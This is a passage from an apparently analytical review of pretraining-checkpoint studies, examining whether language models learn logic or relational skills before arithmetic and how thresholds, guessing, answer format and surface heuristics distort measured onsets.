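A model can fail a test because it has not learned the answer format. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of small Qwen2.5 models, then retrained them with 80 random seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the text, the 500-million-parameter models split into two groups. One group scored near 0, mostly because it failed to give a valid option. The other scored 25 percent or more, and guessing among four options would give 25 percent. A jump from 0 to 25 percent in such a test shows when a model learned the answer format.

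The same can happen with true-or-false questions when only an exact "True" or "False" counts. The score stays at 0 until the model uses those words, then rises to about 50 percent through guessing, which is enough to meet a lax threshold. In most of their tests, Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers, regardless of what it would have written. This removes the format problem, but a model can still score points by guessing.

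Testers must also choose which part of the answer to score. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several interleaved sequences, each with its own label. The models learned to continue an interrupted sequence well before they could restart it from its label. In OLMo checkpoints, the ability to continue a translation also appeared before the ability to begin one. A one-word answer such as "True" has no continuation to score, so using one could make a logical skill look late, whereas guessing can make it look early.

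### A five-digit answer against a one-word answer

Suppose that a test counts a five-digit sum as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^5$. For this to reach one half,

$$p = 0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87$$

At a per-digit accuracy of 0.5, the model gets only 3 percent of the sums right, and at 0.8 it still gets just 33 percent. If the answer were a single token, an accuracy of 0.5 on that token would be enough to get half the answers right.

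Suppose that, for two skills, accuracy on each answer token rises from zero by one percentage point every 5 billion training tokens. The skill with a one-token answer reaches the 50 percent threshold at 250 billion tokens. The five-digit sum reaches it at about 435 billion, because all five digits must be correct. The measured gap would be 185 billion tokens, even though both skills developed at the same rate.

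One missed carry can make several digits wrong, so digit errors are not independent. The per-digit accuracy needed to get half of the five-digit answers right ranges from 0.5, if every wrong answer is wrong in all its digits, to 0.9, if no answer has more than one wrong digit. The examples in Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests have answers of one or two digits, and the requirement for two independent digits is 0.71. Answer length would therefore distort their comparison much less than in the five-digit case.

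### Is sudden emergence a product of the metric?

The same calculation is central to a dispute about whether skills ever appear suddenly, which began with skills that emerge as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even in models whose accuracy was no better than chance. But they thought this was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

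Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric explains most of it. If the accuracy per token $p$ rises smoothly with size, then for an answer of $n$ tokens

$$\text{share of correct answers} \approx p^n, \qquad \text{wrong tokens per answer} \approx n(1-p)$$

As the probability $p$ of getting each token right rises, the share of long answers that are entirely correct stays near zero and then shoots up, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, performance rose suddenly when they scored by exact match but smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must change, add or delete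 to get the right answer. With many more questions, even the small models got some answers right. A test of twenty questions is too small to measure such low accuracy, because its lowest score above zero is 5 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring.

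*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions whether edit distance is a good measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 2,000, 1,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has only one. The number of wrong digits could fall smoothly while a model learns what answers look like, before it can calculate any.

Other researchers looked for jumps in continuous measures. Du and colleagues rescored the exams by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The turning point near a loss of 2.2 remained. The Brier score did improve before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter, so the models were learning to spread their probabilities more evenly. The turning point is a bend in the curve rather than a jump, because accuracy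 climbed gradually after it.

Baherwani and colleagues report a more sudden change in single Pythia runs, where the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then leapt between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability can also exaggerate suddenness. If its natural logarithm rises steadily from −10 to 0, the probability is still below 1 percent halfway through the rise and passes 50 percent only in the last 7 percent. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the leap into the one before it. This recovered most of the gain, which indicates that something specific inside the model had changed between the two checkpoints.

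Other results support this to varying degrees. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* compares the log-probabilities of a grammatical sentence and a matching ungrammatical one. For most points of grammar, the difference grew over the same period as accuracy. The swings that Wen and colleagues found also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, but those measures describe the text that a small model produces, such as its word lengths, not its skill at any task.

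Other evidence points to gradual change. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), internal features that represent numbers grew smoothly from the start of language pretraining. The same researchers also trained transformers only on three-digit addition, and these jumped with some random seeds but not others. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. This seems right, but it leaves open which jumps in a given test reflect a change inside the model.

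If accuracy jumps from 5 to 95 percent between two checkpoints, every threshold in between gives the same onset, but if it climbs gradually, the onset depends mostly on which threshold the tester chooses. Trying several thresholds shows which case applies.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) dated skill acquisition from Liu and colleagues' published scores, using five thresholds and two measures that need no threshold, the area under the learning curve and its steepest rise. It tested whether the order in which models learn a composite task and its components is more consistent across models than the order in which they learn that task and unrelated simple ones. The order was slightly more consistent by area and slightly less consistent by steepest rise, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in the main analysis.

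### What an onset comparison must report

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability has emerged: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. Comparing two onsets requires at least the following information.

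- **Criterion:** the threshold, whether it is absolute or relative, how long the model must stay above it, and whether the order survives other thresholds.
- **Questions:** how many there are, what guessing would score, and what a model would score by always giving the same answer.
- **Scoring:** the length of the answers in tokens, the rule for counting one as correct, and a continuous score for both skills.
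- **Prompts:** the exact wording, the number of solved examples, and the result with at least one other wording.
- **Training:** the tokens seen at every tested checkpoint, with each onset given as an interval, and the loss on a shared text if the comparison covers different model series.
- **Runs:** how many there were, how far their onsets differed, and which tasks a model never learned.

A usable result might be that negation appeared between 40 and 60 billion tokens and two-digit addition between 100 and 120 billion, with both ranges holding in four out of five runs and at every threshold from 60 to 90 percent.

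## What checkpoints of open models show about the order

The claim that logic precedes arithmetic rests mostly on the study by Liu and colleagues, which compares more skills across more open models than any other checkpoint study described here. They were testing what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order, that this order is similar across models, and that a combined skill does not appear before its parts. The place of logic and arithmetic in the order was a side matter, covered in part of one sentence in the list of findings. They mention neither in their longer account of the order later in the paper.

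### Ten models and 91 tasks

Liu and colleagues' text lists nine models with public checkpoints: OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo 3 at 7 billion, the two LLM360 models Amber and Crystal, and Pythia at 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion. They left out smaller Pythia models because these performed poorly. Their main table also includes Pythia 2.8B, and the 45 model pairs they report are the pairs among these ten models, but the appendix uses nine models and 36 pairs. The number of tasks also varies, from 91 in the text to between 93 and 107 in the appendix's comparisons. These mismatches probably don't affect the broad result, but they make it hard to tell which tasks and models a given number covers.

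The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, changing a letter to upper case, forming plurals, translating words and naming capitals. The 38 composite tasks chain such operations, so one might turn "run" into "RUNNING". The tasks most relevant to the claim are below, with the number of right answers a model needs to exceed 80 percent.

| Task | Questions | Answer | Needed to exceed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
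| Negation, conjunction, conditional | 12 each | True or false | 10 |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 30 | Correct or incorrect | 25 |
| Choosing the conclusion that follows | 20 | Multiple choice | 17 |
| Puzzles in an invented language | 24 | Multiple choice | 20 |
| Sums such as 5 + 3 | 10 | Number | 9 |
| Calculations such as 4 × 1 | 20 | Number | 17 |
| Two-step and three-step arithmetic | 20 each | Number | 17 |
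| Word problems (three sets) | 30 each | Multiple choice | 25 |
| Finding a person, number or place in a passage | 20 each | Word or number | 17 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (two sets) | 20 each | Name or noun | 17 |

Liu and colleagues report that models learn copying first; then simple string operations, fact extraction and pronoun resolution; then the logic operations and simple world knowledge; and then multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. Fact extraction and pronoun resolution are the closest tasks in the list to relational ones, so this reported order is also the main evidence that models learn relations before arithmetic.

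To measure how far models agree, they ranked the tasks by onset within each model and computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of models. When no two tasks share a rank, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of task $i$ in the two models and $n$ is the number of tasks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and exactly opposite orders give −1. With a threshold of 80 percent, the mean over the 45 pairs was 0.81. The lowest value was 0.64, for OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, and the highest was 0.93, for the pairs among the three OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

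Liu and colleagues count 54 of 76 composite tasks that emerged no earlier than either component, 19 that emerged before one component and three that emerged before both. They do not explain why the total is 76 when they list 38 composites. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, the composite would be last in a third of cases, so 54 of 76, or 71 percent, is well above chance. But that figure counts ties as support for the hypothesis, and ties are common with only about twenty checkpoints. All three composites that emerged before both components involve the first-letter task. The example for that task is a whole sentence, while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word, so the component may have been harder than the composite.

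Liu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. For each task, they averaged the activations at the point where the model begins its answer, using only prompts it answered correctly, and called the result a function vector. Tasks with similar function vectors tended to have similar learning curves. They used this similarity to predict the learning curves of 26 composite tasks without using those tasks' own scores. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model, and were clearly worse when based only on simple tasks.

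None of the 38 listed composites contains a logical or arithmetic step. They combine plurals, gerunds, translation, upper and lower case, reversal, and first and last letters. The results on composites and function vectors therefore support the general idea of an orderly curriculum, but they give no evidence that arithmetic builds on logic or even comes after it.

### From the reported order to the claim

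Liu and colleagues do not argue that logic as such precedes arithmetic as such. To draw that conclusion from their results, one has to accept each of these premises:

1. Models passed the logical tests before arithmetic tests of similar difficulty.
2. Passing a test showed skill, rather than luck or familiarity with the answer format.
3. The models agreed on the order of logic and arithmetic in particular.
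4. Other transformers, trained on other data, would show the same order.

On difficulty, the comparison is uneven. Each logic operation involves a single step, such as deciding whether "A and B" is true when both parts are. The arithmetic that Liu and colleagues place after logic is multistep. Adding 3 and 4 and then multiplying by 2 takes two calculations, and so does their example of a three-step problem, in which the solver starts with 10, subtracts 3 and multiplies by 4. Suppose that a model gets each calculation right with probability $p$, independently of the others. To exceed 80 percent on two calculations in a row, it needs

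$$p > \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$$

A model that gets 85 percent of single calculations right would pass an 80 percent threshold on one-step arithmetic but score only about 72 percent on two-step problems. It could reach that threshold much later on multistep arithmetic than on one-step arithmetic.

The two one-step tasks, with sums such as 5 + 3 and calculations such as 4 × 1, would make a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues leave them out of their account of the order, and their tables give no onset for either task in any model. The tasks appear only as curves in plots of each model's progress, alongside five other arithmetic tasks. The reported order doesn't show whether "A and B" came before 5 + 3, but the scores behind those curves could show this for each model.

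The position of the harder logical tasks in the order is not stated either. If models passed the nonsense syllogisms only after two-step arithmetic, then one-step logic would come before two-step arithmetic and harder logic after it, which would suggest that the order depends on difficulty rather than the type of task. The puzzles in an invented language complicate the comparison further, because they are a sensible test of reasoning but have little to do with connectives or quantifiers. In one example, the solver learns phrases for "black sheep", "white dog" and "black cow" and has to work out "white sheep".

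### Thresholds and guessing

Liu and colleagues defend absolute thresholds on the grounds that they lie above chance for every task. They suggest that crossing a threshold marks when the model's underlying computation starts to work and, plausibly, when a circuit forms. This defence is reasonable for the 80 percent threshold in their main analysis, although a model that guesses can still occasionally pass it by getting ten out of twelve true-or-false questions right.

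It fails for the 50 percent threshold, which they use in their first figure on the order across models and in one comparison in the appendix. For the three true-or-false logic operations, 50 percent is chance level, so a model that guesses can easily get an early onset for "and" but will rarely get one for sums.

Even at 80 percent, the arithmetic tests are harder to pass than the logic tests. A model whose real accuracy is 80 percent on both conjunction and one-digit sums has a 56 percent chance of getting the required ten out of twelve on conjunction, but only a 38 percent chance of getting the required nine out of ten on sums. At a real accuracy of 90 percent, the chances are 89 and 74 percent. The difference is modest, and Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it again makes logic appear to be learned earlier.

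Answer format can also have the opposite effect. The conditional task's answer is "yes" in one of the paper's examples and "True" in another. Scoring requires an exact match, so some correct inferences may have received no credit.

Under a stricter criterion, which required three checkpoints in a row above 80 percent, the mean correlation among nine models was 0.79, close to the 0.81 in the main analysis. Isolated lucky scores therefore do not explain the general agreement between models. This is weaker evidence about the three logic tests, because they are a small part of the task set.

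### What a correlation of 0.81 leaves open

A high correlation over all the tasks is compatible with models learning either logic or arithmetic first. If every model learned 5 + 3 before "A and B", that agreement would raise the correlation as much as agreement on the opposite order.

Models could also disagree completely about logic and arithmetic while agreeing on nearly everything else. Suppose that one model learns three logical tasks at ranks 40 to 42 and three arithmetic tasks at ranks 60 to 62, that another model has these two groups the other way round, and that the remaining 85 tasks have the same ranks in both. Six tasks then differ by 20 places each, and

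$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6 \times 20^2}{91 \times (91^2 - 1)} \approx 0.98$$

The observed mean correlation of 0.81 allows far more disagreement than this. If the ranks of two models were related in the way that two correlated bell curves are, 0.81 would mean that the models put about one in five pairs of tasks in opposite orders, or nearly 800 of the 4,095 pairs that 91 tasks make. At 0.64, the lowest correlation, they would disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs. The pairs they disagree on may or may not include logic and arithmetic.

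Tasks that a model never solved complicate the picture further. Liu and colleagues give all of them one shared rank at the end, so two models that fail the same tasks agree on those tasks' place without having learned them in any order. How much this matters depends on how many there are. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that neither model ever solves, and suppose that the models learn the remaining tasks in completely unrelated orders. The expected correlation is then approximately

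$$\rho \approx \frac{3u}{3u + (1-u)^2}$$

If 30 of the 91 tasks were unsolved in both models, the correlation would be 0.69 even if the models learned the other tasks in unrelated orders. Liu and colleagues don't say how many tasks went unsolved, but they note that composites involving reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training. Twelve of their composites require reversing a whole word, and if both models failed all twelve, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.34.

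Shared failures are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. If they were the main source, the correlation should fall at a lower threshold, which should leave fewer tasks unsolved. In the appendix, the correlation was higher at a 50 percent threshold, with a mean of 0.86. Some of that increase could come from more tasks being passed at the very first checkpoints, which also creates ties, but models probably do learn tasks as different as copying a string and translating a word in a common order. It is unclear whether this extends to much more similar tasks.

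Agreement between models also follows size at least as much as family. OLMo 2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size from another developer with other training data, but only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. OLMo 2 13B agrees much better with OLMo 3 7B (0.93) and Crystal (0.89). Larger models may learn some skills in a different order, or small models may fail the same hard tasks. The correlations cannot distinguish these explanations, which matters here because arithmetic is a likely candidate for both a skill learned in a different order and a hard task that small models fail.

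The order is much less consistent across models when onset is defined relative to each model's best score. The mean correlation among nine models was 0.53 when onset meant reaching half of that score and 0.50 when it meant reaching 80 percent. The correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B was 0.09 with the first threshold and 0.08 with the second, so the order in one gave almost no information about the order in the other.

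Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to relative thresholds, which tend to count weak models as having skills they barely have. That is a fair explanation, but there may be a second cause. Under absolute thresholds, the unsolved tasks all shared a rank. A relative threshold breaks up this tie because it gives nearly every task its own onset, including many that never reach 80 percent. Some of the agreement under absolute thresholds may therefore come from both models failing the same tasks. Recomputing the correlation using only tasks that both models solved could separate the two causes.

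The reported order could well hold in every run, and none of this evidence shows that logic came after arithmetic in any model. A table of when each model began to learn three logic operations and four open-answer arithmetic tasks would test the order directly, and much better than the overall correlation does.

### How widely the order holds

Crystal was trained on a code-heavy data mixture and Amber on mostly natural language, yet the orders in which they learned skills correlated at 0.87. Pythia is older and was trained on different data. If models this different share a common order, that order does not depend on the details of one training recipe. A larger number of similar runs would be less informative because they could not test this.

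But each model is a single run, and on a test of ten or twelve questions, a different seed could easily shift an onset by more than the gap between two onsets. The four Pythia models also shared their training text, so their results are not independent. In their plot captions, Liu and colleagues note some instabilities in Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, the two largest models, so a first crossing is least likely to mark a lasting change in those two.

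The study covers at most the first trillion tokens, which is a quarter or less of the OLMo 2 models' pretraining, so it ends before any annealing stage. It counts a task that a model learns later as unsolved. "Late" can therefore mean that the model needed more training or that it needed text it had not yet been trained on.

### School mathematics in Pythia 12B

In 2021, before most of these model series existed, *Probing Across Time* by Leo Liu and colleagues examined when RoBERTa learns different kinds of knowledge. RoBERTa is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. The later study of the implicit curriculum, by Emmy Liu and colleagues, cites the paper as evidence that models acquire syntactic and factual knowledge at different rates. The paper is mainly of historical interest here, because neither kind of knowledge is arithmetic.

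For arithmetic, *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) uses a much finer set of tests. It covers 44 of the 229 kindergarten to eighth-grade skills in the Common Core, the school mathematics standard that 41 US states have adopted. The 44 skills range from comparing two written numbers between 1 and 10 to solving pairs of linear equations. *MathCAMPS* leaves out, among others, skills that require drawings or explanations, because a program cannot easily generate and mark such problems.

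For each skill, Mishra and colleagues wrote a set of rules that generates problems in symbols. The rules for first-grade addition and subtraction, for example, exclude any problem in which an intermediate value exceeds 20. Software calculated the answers, and GPT-4 turned the symbols into word problems. To catch errors, GPT-4 also translated each word problem back into symbols without seeing the original, and the problem was discarded if the two versions had different answers. When the researchers checked 245 problems by hand, 30 did not match the original symbols, and this method had caught 25 of them. The final set has 4,900 problems, or about 110 per skill, so a skill's score depends much less on luck than a score on ten sums.

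Mishra and colleagues gave these problems to checkpoints of Pythia 12B. They believed this was the first analysis of how mathematical skills develop during a language model's training. Only seven of the 44 skills reached 30 percent accuracy. If onset had been defined by an absolute threshold of 80 percent, at least 37 skills would have had no onset and tied for last place. Liu and colleagues cite the work as showing, more broadly, that mathematical skills emerge in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, even though the training text comes in random order.

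This agrees with the implicit curriculum hypothesis for mathematics, since easier skills tend to come first. The match with school grades is probably loose, because the finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested did better on sixth-grade skills than on fifth-grade skills. Average accuracy was 91 percent on first-grade skills, 59 percent on fifth-grade skills, 78 percent on sixth-grade skills and 38 percent on eighth-grade skills.

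The tests include no separate logical tasks, so they cannot show whether models learn logic before arithmetic. They include one relational task in the sense used here, comparing two numbers, which is a kindergarten skill. But the Common Core also expects kindergarteners to add and subtract within 5, so a model that followed the curriculum could learn either skill first. An early checkpoint may also fail because of the story or the prompt, which contained a single solved example, rather than because of the arithmetic.

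The comparison with child development by Shah and colleagues covers both numerical ability and fluid reasoning, the ability to find rules in unfamiliar problems, but it does not show whether models learn logic or arithmetic first. It identifies the window of training in which the models most resembled children, not the point at which each ability appeared. A model could start to calculate correctly before, during or after that window, and could get better at arithmetic while becoming less like a child.

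### Addition and Boolean logic in OLMo 2

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) mainly examined whether circuits are specific to a task, but it also followed addition and logic in the same model, OLMo 2 1B, throughout pretraining. It tested eight checkpoints from the main stage of about 4 trillion tokens and two from separate annealing runs of about 51 billion tokens each.

In the addition task, the model had to complete prompts such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Accuracy stayed near chance through the main stage, which covered about 4 trillion tokens, and then rose from 2 to 37 percent with annealing, which added roughly one percent more training. If both numbers lie between 10 and 99, always answering 109, the most common sum, would be right 1.1 percent of the time.

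Li and Subramani think the late rise in arithmetic probably occurred because the annealing data emphasize material resembling the test tasks. The developers of OLMo 2 had added synthetic mathematics at that stage. The learning rate changed at the same time as the data, so either could have contributed. The late rise is therefore good evidence that models can learn arithmetic late in an ordinary training run, but not that they must.

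Some of the rise may also come from the model getting better at following the prompt. In another of the tasks, a short passage gives the colours of several objects, and the model has to choose the letter of the right colour for one of them. This requires no calculation, yet accuracy rose from 38 to 98 percent with annealing. Accuracy on an easy set of multiple-choice school science questions also rose, from 27 to 60 percent. Since the model became much better at several unrelated tests at once, it probably learned something about answering tests.

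The logical task was to evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Li and Subramani plot accuracy on it at every checkpoint but state no values, and it is unclear from their text whether the model had learned any logic for most of the main stage. They name addition, the science questions and the colour task as staying near chance for most of that stage, and leaving out Boolean logic could mean that the model had learned some by then. But their overall summary describes accuracy as around chance for most of training without making an exception for logic, and they don't list Boolean logic among the tasks that improved sharply with annealing. Guessing would give about 50 percent on a true-or-false task, so logic could appear far ahead of a task at 2 percent even if the model could do neither.

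For relations, the same checkpoints give clearer evidence. In one task, a sentence names two people, says that one of them gave something away, and stops just before the name of the recipient. Li and Subramani identified the components most important for this task and removed them. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, this lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random components of the same kinds. The extra loss was 50 to 70 percent of the model's original accuracy. Some components were therefore already helping with this task almost 4 trillion tokens before addition began to improve rapidly. This fits the order that Liu and colleagues found, in which fact extraction and pronouns come early. However, a model can pick the right name here without representing who gave what to whom, by choosing the name that has appeared only once.

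A result from fully trained models points the other way. Li and Subramani gave the same addition and Boolean tasks to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The last column below corrects the Boolean score for guessing, assuming that half the answers are "true".

| Model | Two-digit addition | Boolean logic | Boolean logic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 64% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 96% | 57% | 14% |
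| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 72% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 99% | 66% | 32% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 88% | 76% |

Every model was better at adding two-digit numbers than at evaluating short Boolean expressions, even before the correction. With an absolute threshold, a finished model's scores can sometimes show which skill it learned first, though final scores usually reveal little about the order of learning. Llama 3.2 3B ended its training at 100 percent on addition and 72 percent on Boolean logic, so it must have crossed 80 percent on addition. Unless its Boolean score once exceeded 80 percent and later fell, it never crossed that threshold on logic, and so learned addition first by the criterion that Liu and colleagues used.

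The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differed in difficulty. Liu and colleagues compared logic problems with a single connective to arithmetic problems with two calculations in a row, and found that logic was learned earlier. Li and Subramani compared logic problems with two connectives, one of them in brackets, to a single calculation, and found that addition was learned earlier.

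| Evidence | Relational or logical task | Arithmetic task | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ten models | One connective | Two calculations | Logic |
| Li and Subramani, OLMo 2 1B | Naming the recipient | Two-digit addition | Relational task |
| Li and Subramani, Llama 3.2 3B | Nested Boolean expression | Two-digit addition | Addition, judging by final scores |

The models also differ in their training data, so difficulty may not be the only cause. A direct check would test the same checkpoints on problems with one or two logical connectives and problems with one or two calculations, using enough questions of each kind. Pythia 12B and the OLMo 2 models would be good choices because their checkpoints are public and earlier results exist for comparison.

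## Relational and logical answers that come from surface cues

A model can answer a relational or logical question correctly by following a surface heuristic instead of using the relation or the logic. Such a heuristic relies on cues such as how common a word is or where it appears in the prompt, and it often gives the right answer. If a checkpoint passes a test this way, the recorded onset marks when the model learned the heuristic. Tests with two possible answers are the most vulnerable to this problem, although models use heuristics in arithmetic too.

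### France or Brazil?

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They used nine kinds of comparison, including the populations of US states, university endowments and the birth years of famous people.

France covers 551,500 square kilometres and appears about 211.6 million times in the OLMo 2 training text. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres but appears only 67.3 million times. Three rules that a model might follow give different answers, depending on the order of the names in the prompt.

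| Rule | "France and Brazil" | "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the country with more mentions | France | France |
| Choose the first name in the prompt | France | Brazil |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Brazil |

Asking about every pair in both orders reveals a model that always chooses the first name, because that model gets exactly one of the two orders right.

To find out which rule a checkpoint followed, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the model's choice from a few measured quantities:

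$$P(\text{model chooses } e_1) = \sigma\Big(b + w_f \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\Big)$$

The numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$ count how often the training text has mentioned the two countries up to that checkpoint, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their true areas, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $b$ measures only a preference for the first or last name, because every pair appears in both orders and any preference for a particular country cancels out. For France and Brazil, with base-10 logarithms and the full counts, the log ratio is +0.50 for frequency and −1.19 for area, so a large $w_f$ pushes the prediction towards France and a large $w_v$ pushes it towards Brazil.

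Chan and colleagues then removed each of the three terms in turn and measured how much less accurately the formula predicted the model's choices. If removing the frequency term reduced accuracy the most, they concluded that frequency had the most influence on the model's choices at that checkpoint.

The frequency rule works quite well because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often. The correlation between the logarithms of mentions and area is 0.62. If these logarithms were jointly normal, a model could get about 71 percent of pairs right by choosing the country with more mentions, without knowing the area of any country.

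### How much comparison text a small model needed

Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on natural text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. Each run made two passes over about a billion tokens, and they used three seeds. In every run, the frequency rule dominated at first, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. After that, the outcome depended on the share of comparison sentences.

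| Comparison sentences | Position rule | True comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Short phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The comparison sentences had the same wording as the test, so the models could have memorized the answers. In a further run with 1 percent comparison text, Chan and colleagues withheld a random fifth of the country pairs from those sentences. The countries' areas came to predict the model's choices about as well on the withheld pairs as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of pairs.

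Chan and colleagues also resampled the natural text so that every country appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and the models learned the true comparison sooner. The heuristic therefore seems to arise because some countries are mentioned more than others, though the researchers acknowledge that the resampling also changed what the text was about.

### The same comparison in OLMo 2

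The OLMo 2 models were trained without added comparison sentences, but they went through the phases in the same order. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept using the position rule and never learned the task in the main stage of pretraining. The 13-billion model began to use the areas at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model at about 400 billion tokens. Accuracy alone shows these phases much less clearly.

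| Tokens | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 62.9% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 61.5% |
| About 400 billion | 50.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| About 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| About 2 trillion | 51.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| Last checkpoint tested | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

The 13-billion model scored 68.2 percent at both 17 billion and 1 trillion tokens, but it was starting to use the areas only at the later checkpoint. The 7-billion model had its best score at 17 billion tokens and never learned the comparison. With a threshold of 60 percent, all four models would appear to acquire the skill within the first 17 billion tokens. A threshold of 80 percent avoids that mistake but dates the skill late. The 32-billion model first passed it at about 700 billion tokens, and the 13-billion model never did.

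Chan and colleagues also asked which of two things is *smaller*, where choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong. At 9 billion tokens, frequency still dominated the 32-billion-parameter model's answers on eight of the nine tasks in this form, which suggests that the early scores don't reflect partial knowledge of the areas. Since even this checkpoint is rather late for the frequency phase, they reran the first 1,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that frequency dominated seven of the nine tasks by step 200.

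The position rule was most obvious when the 32-billion-parameter model compared birth years after 84 billion training tokens. For 72.5 percent of the pairs, it chose whichever person came second in the prompt. It was right in both orders for 19.5 percent of the pairs, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

### Matching a sentence to others of its kind

The country comparison requires the model to recall facts from training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) instead tests a relation that depends on the prompt. Each prompt lists four labelled sentences, then a fifth without a label. For example, two sentences about food are labelled "foo", two favourable reviews are labelled "bar", and the fifth sentence is about a steak. The model should continue with "foo" because the steak belongs with the food.

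A model could also copy any label that appears twice, which would be right about half the time. To test for this, Gao and Gao used a second version of each prompt in which all four labels are different, so the model has to find a sentence of the same kind and use its label. They scored whether the model gave a higher probability to the label of a food sentence than to the label of a review.

They ran both versions on checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B. Both models copied a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, which was 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B model. Next, the models mostly stopped giving a label when none had repeated, between 315 and 839 billion tokens in the 1B model and before 42 billion in the 7B model. Retrieval by kind came last. The 7B model preferred the right label by 630 billion tokens, while the 1B model still preferred the wrong one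 after 4 trillion.

Gao and Gao argue that the parts have to appear in this order, because a model can't match sentences by kind until it stores the kind of each sentence along with its label. But the date for the 7-billion-parameter model is uncertain. They used thirty prompts per checkpoint, and the model's accuracy at 630 billion tokens was 67 percent, which a model guessing between the two labels would reach about 5 percent of the time. They also tested six checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, and all six were at chance.

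Both studies are evidence against the idea that relational tasks as a group are learned before arithmetic tasks of equal difficulty. By 9 billion tokens, OLMo 2 1B had components that helped it name the recipient of a gift. At the end of the main pretraining stage, after 4 trillion tokens, it still could not compare countries by area or match a sentence to others of its kind.

This doesn't fully refute the claim, because neither study tested arithmetic of matched difficulty on the same checkpoints. The country comparison also requires knowing the countries' areas, so the delay could come from learning the areas rather than learning to compare them. Putting both areas in the prompt would help separate these explanations.

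The onset also depended heavily on the data. When comparison text made up 1 percent of the training data, a 163-million-parameter model learned within about 260 million tokens what OLMo 2 7B had not learned after 3.9 trillion tokens.

### Following a chain or counting minus signs

Suppose that a = +1, b = −a, c = −b and d = +c. What is d? Following the chain gives b = −1, c = +1 and d = +1. But there is a quicker way. If $m$ is the number of minus signs in the chain, then

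$$d = (-1)^m$$

Here there are two minus signs, so d is +1. Small transformers trained on such chains quickly learn to pass this relational test by counting the minus signs and checking whether their number is even or odd. A single layer can count the signs across the whole prompt at once, whereas following the chain takes one step after another.

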